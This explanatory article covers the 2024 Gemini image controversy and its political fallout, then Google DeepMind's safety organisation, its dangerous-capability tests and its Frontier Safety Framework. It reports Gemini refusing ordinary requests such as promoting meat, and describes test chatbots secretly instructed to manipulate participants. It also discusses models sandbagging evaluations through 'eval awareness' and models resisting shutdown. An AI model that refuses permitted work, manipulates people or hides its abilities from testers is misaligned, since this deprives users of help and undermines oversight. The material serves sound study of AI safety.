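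| Measure | Plain request | With diversity instruction | With instruction and facts from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: accuracy of groups shown | 64.9 | 56.5 | 69.0 |
| Race: excess diversity | 19.0 | 29.7 | 14.7 |
| Gender: accuracy of groups shown | 78.4 | 70.7 | 78.4 |
| Gender: excess diversity | 5.2 | 21.2 | 4.7 |

Wan and colleagues summarise the effect as a 181.66% rise in divergence from the real level of diversity and an 11.03% fall in factual accuracy. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell by less. The 181.66% figure makes the change sound larger than it is, because it averages a 57% rise for race with a 307% rise for gender, and the gender figure is so large mainly because it started near zero. For race, the average picture went from about 1.3 surplus groups to 2.1.

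In the gender data, one row of DALL-E 3 results matches a Stable Diffusion row in all four numbers, which looks like a copying error. The other diversity instruction gave almost the same result for DALL-E 3, so the conclusion probably still holds. The plain requests may not be a clean baseline if OpenAI was already adding diversity to prompts internally.

The last column of the table shows the results of a possible remedy, in which a language model first looked up who took part in the event and then added those facts to the request. This brought accuracy back to the starting level for gender and above it for race. The test favours this method because the looked-up facts and the correct answers both came from Wikipedia. Still, a general instruction to diversify produced historical errors in another company's model, and looking up the history first removed many of them.

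### The text answers and Pichai's memo

The argument continued after Google paused the images of people, because users had begun to post Gemini's written answers. In one that went viral on 25 February, the chatbot was asked whether Elon Musk's tweets or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society and replied that it was "difficult to say definitively". It gave a similar answer about libertarians and Stalin, though by the time Michigan Public reported on it, the chatbot was replying that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, said Gemini also would not help to promote meat or sell a goldfish.

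Image rewriting cannot have caused any of this. Some of it resembles Raghavan's second fault, since a chatbot tuned to avoid controversy may decline to rank anyone or promote anything. But caution alone does not explain every case. *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) reports that when Gemini was asked to compare Hitler with Barack Obama instead of Musk, it called the question "inappropriate and misleading". An evenly cautious system should have treated the two questions alike. However, chatbots choose their words partly at random, and people share the worst answers, so a few screenshots are poor evidence of a consistent lean. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin nevertheless accepted in March that Gemini had a lean. He said "We haven't fully understood why it leans left in many cases" and that Google had not intended it.

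Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, addressed the text and the pictures in a memo to staff on 27 February, which Albergotti (2024) printed in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, and stronger evaluations and red-teaming. Neither he nor Raghavan described what Google had tested before the launch. Pichai also urged staff to build on the million-token context window and the open models, which he said people had received well.

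### Competing explanations

Albergotti argued that the affair "isn't really about bias". In his account, Google rushed to catch up with competitors and made technical errors in fine-tuning and in the guardrails around a sound model, and nobody had intended to depict the pope as a woman. The results from DALL-E 3 fit this view, as do the comments of Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI. He told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff probably lacked the resources to solve it in the time available. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics group, also blamed poor execution, saying the company had not applied AI ethics with the necessary expertise, which includes planning for foreseeable uses.

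Thompson first accused Google of timidity, but after seeing the text answers he blamed its culture. He argued that a search monopoly had sheltered employees who thought they should tell users what to believe, and he called for their removal and Pichai's. He quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who pointed out that a picture of Vikings is an ordinary request, so anyone could have predicted the result. Former employees told Block and Reingold, writing for The Free Press, that diversity goals had come to outweigh product quality. Much of their evidence is about hiring, and their main source, Shaun Maguire, left Google's investment arm in 2019, well before Gemini. The investment arm called his claims baseless.

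These explanations are compatible, because one is about how the errors arose and the other is about why Google released the feature with them. Silver's point that a few historical prompts would have exposed the fault is hard to rebut. If Solana's sources are right about the warning, somebody had found it. But the same sources described isolated teams and a company with nobody in charge, where offers of help got lost. Such disorganization could explain a bad launch even if ideology played little part.

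Phan asked why so many people saw a plot in what looked like a brittle technical fix. In her view, the pictures appealed to an existing fear among some white people of being replaced, and the outrage over imaginary erasures drew attention away from the real treatment of marginalised workers in AI companies. This may help explain the scale of the reaction and the language some critics used. But Phan accepted that the pictures were inaccurate, and a person with no interest in the culture war could still object to a false picture of 1943.

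### The return of the feature and the effect on Alphabet

Hassabis said on 26 February that he hoped to have the feature back within a few weeks, but it took six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement of its return to 28 August. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying users would get the feature first, in English, with a newer model, Imagen 3. Google said it had improved its test sets and red-teaming. It ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessive gore, violence or sex.

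Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.4% on 26 February 2024. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* put the total fall since the pause at 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, while the S&P 500 index lost 0.3%. The gap suggests a cause specific to the company, though investors may have worried more about Google's ability to compete in AI than about the pictures. The shares later recovered, rising from $137.57 at the close on 26 February to about $323 two years later.

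### India's advisory

In India, the dispute was over a text answer. A user on X posted an exchange in which Gemini, asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Deccan Herald's *Is Modi fascist?* reports that Gemini gave more guarded answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the answer about Modi broke India's IT rules and several provisions of its criminal code.

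On 1 March, India's technology ministry told platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups protested that this could put them out of business, and the ministry withdrew the requirement on 15 March (Nachiappan, *India's Nimble AI Approach*, 2024). The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the measure to Gemini's answer about Modi. Gemini was probably not the only cause, since the IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* describes the measure as a continuation of a December 2023 notice about deepfakes. Such advisories are not binding under Indian law.

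### The US order on "woke AI"

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the US House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Alphabet on 2 March 2024 demanding documents about Gemini's creation and training. The House Judiciary Committee (2024) said it was investigating whether the Biden administration had pressed technology companies to censor Americans. Jordan later sent similar demands to 16 companies, including Alphabet, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

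The most lasting response was an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* gives as its first example a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It clearly refers to Google's model, though it doesn't name the company. It attributes the changes to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy, which is closer to Thompson's explanation than to Raghavan's.

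The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, and does not regulate the private market. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the disclosure part of the second principle by publishing documents such as the model's standing instructions. Publishing its reported rewriting rules might have helped Google meet the neutrality principle, but the images of 1943 soldiers would still have been inaccurate.

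The order's definition covers models that produce text, so an image generator like Imagen 2 falls outside it. The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), partly fills this gap by telling agencies to apply it to image tools "where practicable". For every language model they buy, agencies must ask for a usage policy, a summary of the model's design and testing, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for more, including standing instructions, content filters and the results of bias tests that use matched pairs of political questions. Such tests would help show whether differences like the one between Gemini's answers about Musk and Obama form a pattern.

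Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the guidance reads more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than like the politically charged order. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

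The order was still in force in autumn 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy issued contracting instructions in May, and that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers template clauses and told them compliance was mandatory.

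## The AI Safety and Alignment organisation and its tests for dangerous capabilities

On 21 February 2024, the day before Google paused the Gemini app's generation of images of people, Google DeepMind announced an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with what people want and value. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, led the organisation. Her doctoral research was on robots that infer people's goals, and she had also worked for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company.

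TechCrunch reported that the organisation would combine existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers. One new team, in the United States, would work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems that can do any task a person can. Other teams would build safeguards into Gemini. Their near-term tasks included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and keeping the models from amplifying bias. The organisation also planned to study longer-term dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists or destabilises society.

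Dragan told TechCrunch that work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks were compatible, because the technical remedies often "blur together". Some remedies clearly help with both. A model that can detect gaps in its knowledge is safer to consult about a rash and would be easier to supervise if it were running a laboratory. Other remedies are less transferable. For example, a filter that catches bad medical advice would not stop a model from concealing its capabilities.

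### TechCrunch's doubts and the replies

TechCrunch was sceptical about Google's motives, because the new safety organisation was convenient to announce when policymakers were unhappy about false and deceptive answers from Gemini. With the right prompt, Gemini would write deceptive material about the coming US presidential election. It also made up a play-by-play of a future Super Bowl, and false claims about the Titan submersible disaster with matching citations. Google would not say how many people it planned to hire for the organisation.

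Later growth suggests that the investment was real. In October 2024, Shah and colleagues reported that the AGI Safety and Alignment team, one part of Dragan's organisation, had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, making it about 90% larger than at the start of 2023. They gave no headcount, so the team may still have been small. But much of the growth came before the announcement, which suggests that Google was already expanding this work rather than starting it in response to bad press.

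TechCrunch also wondered why Google DeepMind needed a second team on the control of very capable AI when it already had one in London, called Scalable Alignment. Google did not explain, and TechCrunch could only guess that it wanted a team near its headquarters. The structure that Shah and colleagues described in October was tidier:

- AGI Safety and Alignment worked on existential risk. One half, AGI Alignment, included subteams on interpretability and on overseeing very capable systems. The other, Frontier Safety, ran the dangerous-capability evaluations.
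- Gemini Safety handled safety training for the current Gemini models.
- Voices of All in Alignment worked on how models should deal with people's differing values and viewpoints.

With oversight now a subteam of AGI Alignment, the two overlapping efforts had probably merged.

TechCrunch reported that Dragan would split time between Google DeepMind and a Berkeley lab, and suggested that the problems were serious enough to need a full-time director. Dragan replied that the two lines of research complemented each other, but that didn't settle whether there was enough time for both. A better answer came in a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, in which Dragan announced a leave from Berkeley to take the job. Underline's short biography, *Anca Dragan*, also mentions the leave. A professor on leave can still supervise a lab, so TechCrunch was not necessarily wrong.

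Shah and colleagues reported disappointing results from some of the team's early research. One long-standing idea for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors is debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. In theory, a judge who hears a good debate about a document should do almost as well as one who can read it, but in the team's experiments, judges with only the debate did significantly worse. Weak judges who had the same information as the debaters did no better with a debate than without one. Shah and colleagues thought the arguments were good and the judging was poor, so they began training models to be better judges.

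### What a dangerous-capability evaluation can show

Dragan told TechCrunch that another unsolved problem was how to be confident that a model won't misbehave in rare cases that testing is unlikely to find. Dangerous-capability evaluations avoid part of this problem by measuring the most a model can do rather than what it usually does. Testers choose a task that resembles a step towards severe harm, such as breaking into a server, and see whether the model can complete it.

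Success on a test shows that the model has the ability, at least under test conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or the testers may not have found how to get the model to do it. Testers can try clearer instructions, give the model software tools, allow many attempts or fine-tune it for the task. Researchers call this elicitation, and a failure is reassuring only if the testers did it thoroughly.

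The number of attempts can make a large difference. If a model can break into a server once in every 20 attempts on average, a tester who runs it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting in at least once. Attackers who download a model can also fine-tune it, and may have far more time than the testers did.

Google DeepMind's main work on testing for dangerous capabilities in early 2024 was *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a March paper by Phuong and colleagues that tested Gemini 1.0. Shah and colleagues called its set of tests the broadest yet published and believed that it had influenced tests at other organisations. They also wrote that the evaluations of Gemini 1.5 were enough to rule out extreme risk "with high confidence".

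Both claims are the lab's judgements of its own work, and Dragan, one of the three people who made them, ran the organisation responsible for the tests. Outsiders can check the first by comparing published test suites, though a suite can be broad without each test being thorough. The second is harder to check because it depends on how well the testers drew out the model's abilities and how closely the tasks resemble what a real attacker would do.

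### The results for Gemma 2

The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives results for a 27-billion-weight open model alongside two Gemini models:

| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: InterCode-CTF, the easiest set | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 | 34 of 76 |
| Hacking: Google DeepMind's own set | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Hacking: Hack the Box | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
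| Self-proliferation: whole challenges | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation: milestones | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
| Persuasion: people who clicked a suspicious link | 18% | 36% | 34% |
| Persuasion: people who ran unexplained code | 14% | 17% | 11% |

In the hacking challenges, the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. The three sets of challenges are useful together because each measures a different range of ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved more than twice as many of the easiest challenges as Ultra, but every model scored zero on the hardest set, so that set alone could not have shown the difference.

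Self-proliferation means that a model copies itself or other AI agents onto new machines and obtains the computing power to keep them running. One challenge was to set up an open-source language model on a cloud server. Gemma 2 failed all ten challenges, including the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet, but it passed nearly half of the milestones, smaller steps that the researchers tested separately.

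Those two results are consistent because errors accumulate over a long task. If a model gets each step right half the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a five-step task only about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it will complete the task 59% of the time. A score of zero on whole tasks therefore shows little about how close a model is to succeeding, and the milestones are a better guide. The researchers also estimated how much help an expert would have to give for a model to finish every challenge. They measured this help in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Ultra needed 13,026 bits, Gemma 2 needed 12,462, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model, needed 11,046, only 15% less than Ultra.

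For the persuasion tests, the researchers recruited people online and told them they would be talking to a chatbot that helps people learn. The chatbot had secret instructions to get them to click a suspicious link, find a researcher's email address or run code whose purpose they couldn't see. Many complied, but the report suggests this was because they trusted the setting of a paid study. The results for Gemini 1.0 Pro support this explanation, since it was the weakest model but got 43% of participants to click the link, more than any other.

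In another test, participants received a £20 bonus, and the chatbot tried to persuade them to give as much of it as possible to charity. Average donations ranged from £2.61 to £4.10, and did not differ significantly between the models or from what people gave when simply asked how much they wanted to donate. But after a friendly conversation, 80% of participants said they felt a personal connection with Gemma 2, compared with 69% for Ultra.

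The report contains much less evidence on weapons. The researchers tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers with multiple-choice questions and concluded that it was low, but gave no scores. Such a test can show that a model lacks basic knowledge, but it is a poor measure of how much the model could help someone who already has some expertise.

The results are good evidence that Gemma 2 could not carry out a serious attack by itself. The evidence is weaker for altered versions, because the researchers tested Google's own instruction-tuned models. At the start of 2024, Ultra had been Google's most capable model, and people could use it only through Google's servers. By August anyone could download a model that beat it on the easiest hacking challenges and on the self-proliferation milestones. *Gemma 2* nevertheless repeats the argument from the first Gemma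 release that the added risk was "negligible", and adds that Google had received no reports of malicious use of Gemma.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Test results are of little use unless a company has decided how to respond to them. In February Dragan had said that a framework for judging the risks of models would come "soon", and Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts it as the third such policy from a frontier AI company. Shah and colleagues compared it with the earlier ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, but noted that Google had to apply its framework to many products that use its models, while a smaller company might have only one chatbot.

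The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could, without precautions, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind tests its models for early signs of these levels and plans safeguards for when a model reaches one. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It provided for safeguards on security and on how Google deploys the model.

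Critics pointed out that the framework contained no commitments. Shah and colleagues agreed, but replied that the science was at an early stage, that best practice would have to change, and that what mattered was whether the work got done, as it had for Gemini 1.5. They also acknowledged that they were still working out which safeguards each capability level should trigger.

The reply is partly reasonable, since a detailed promise based on immature science could turn out to be the wrong one. But testing a model that is expected to pass is fairly easy. A commitment matters most when a model fails its tests and the safeguards would delay a product, which did not happen with Gemini 1.5. Google could also have committed to a process, such as publishing test results before each release, without settling the technical details.

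Google DeepMind has revised the framework three times, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety*. The September version, covered in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), also added "harmful manipulation", the misuse of a persuasive model to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the lab had developed new tests for it, including studies with human participants. Better tests were needed because the 2024 persuasion tests had found little difference between models.

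The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026 and adds a second kind of threshold, called tracked capability levels, in some areas. The outside analysis welcomed these and a stricter security standard, and judged the framework better overall. It also found the new governance section thin, and objected that the framework still depended on Google's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. The lab's claim about Gemini 1.5 similarly depended on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

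### The organisation in 2026

Dragan still appeared to lead AI Safety and Alignment in July 2026, when her profile on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI gave her title as director. Rohin Shah headed the AGI Safety and Alignment team when Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. Shah expected researchers to foresee many problems and be able to work on them step by step, though he saw some risk that models would behave differently once they were powerful enough to take over.

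According to Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a job notice from August, the team's work now includes building controls for the AI agents that Google DeepMind uses internally, in case they are misaligned. The team also studies "eval awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a dangerous-capability evaluation could fail it on purpose, and more thorough elicitation might not reveal this. Gemini Safety also still exists. Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* describes output filters and training to refuse requests as insufficient for agents that plan and act over long periods.

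The leadership above Dragan changed on 5 August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was handing over the daily running of Google DeepMind and becoming its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took charge of the lab and reports to Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* describes a company struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, with a major Gemini model months late. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but that the lab had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

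Later that month, news emerged that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. Staff feared that they would lose independence and know less about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in Google DeepMind, but managers refused, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

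Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, said it would keep its staffing, computing resources and access to Google DeepMind, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* for the Russian technology site iXBT. If Google keeps those promises, the tests need not suffer. But the testers will now belong to a division whose job includes defending the company to governments, which may make unwelcome results harder to publish. Google had argued the other way in 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

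The responsibility team was probably never part of Dragan's organisation. In October 2024, Shah and colleagues did not list it as part of the organisation, and they described Google's Ethics and Responsibility teams as collaborators. King, not Dragan, led the team in 2026. A reorganisation between those dates could have joined the two for a time, but there is no sign of one. Their work overlaps, since the Gemma 2 evaluations also covered the weapons risks that the responsibility team tests for.
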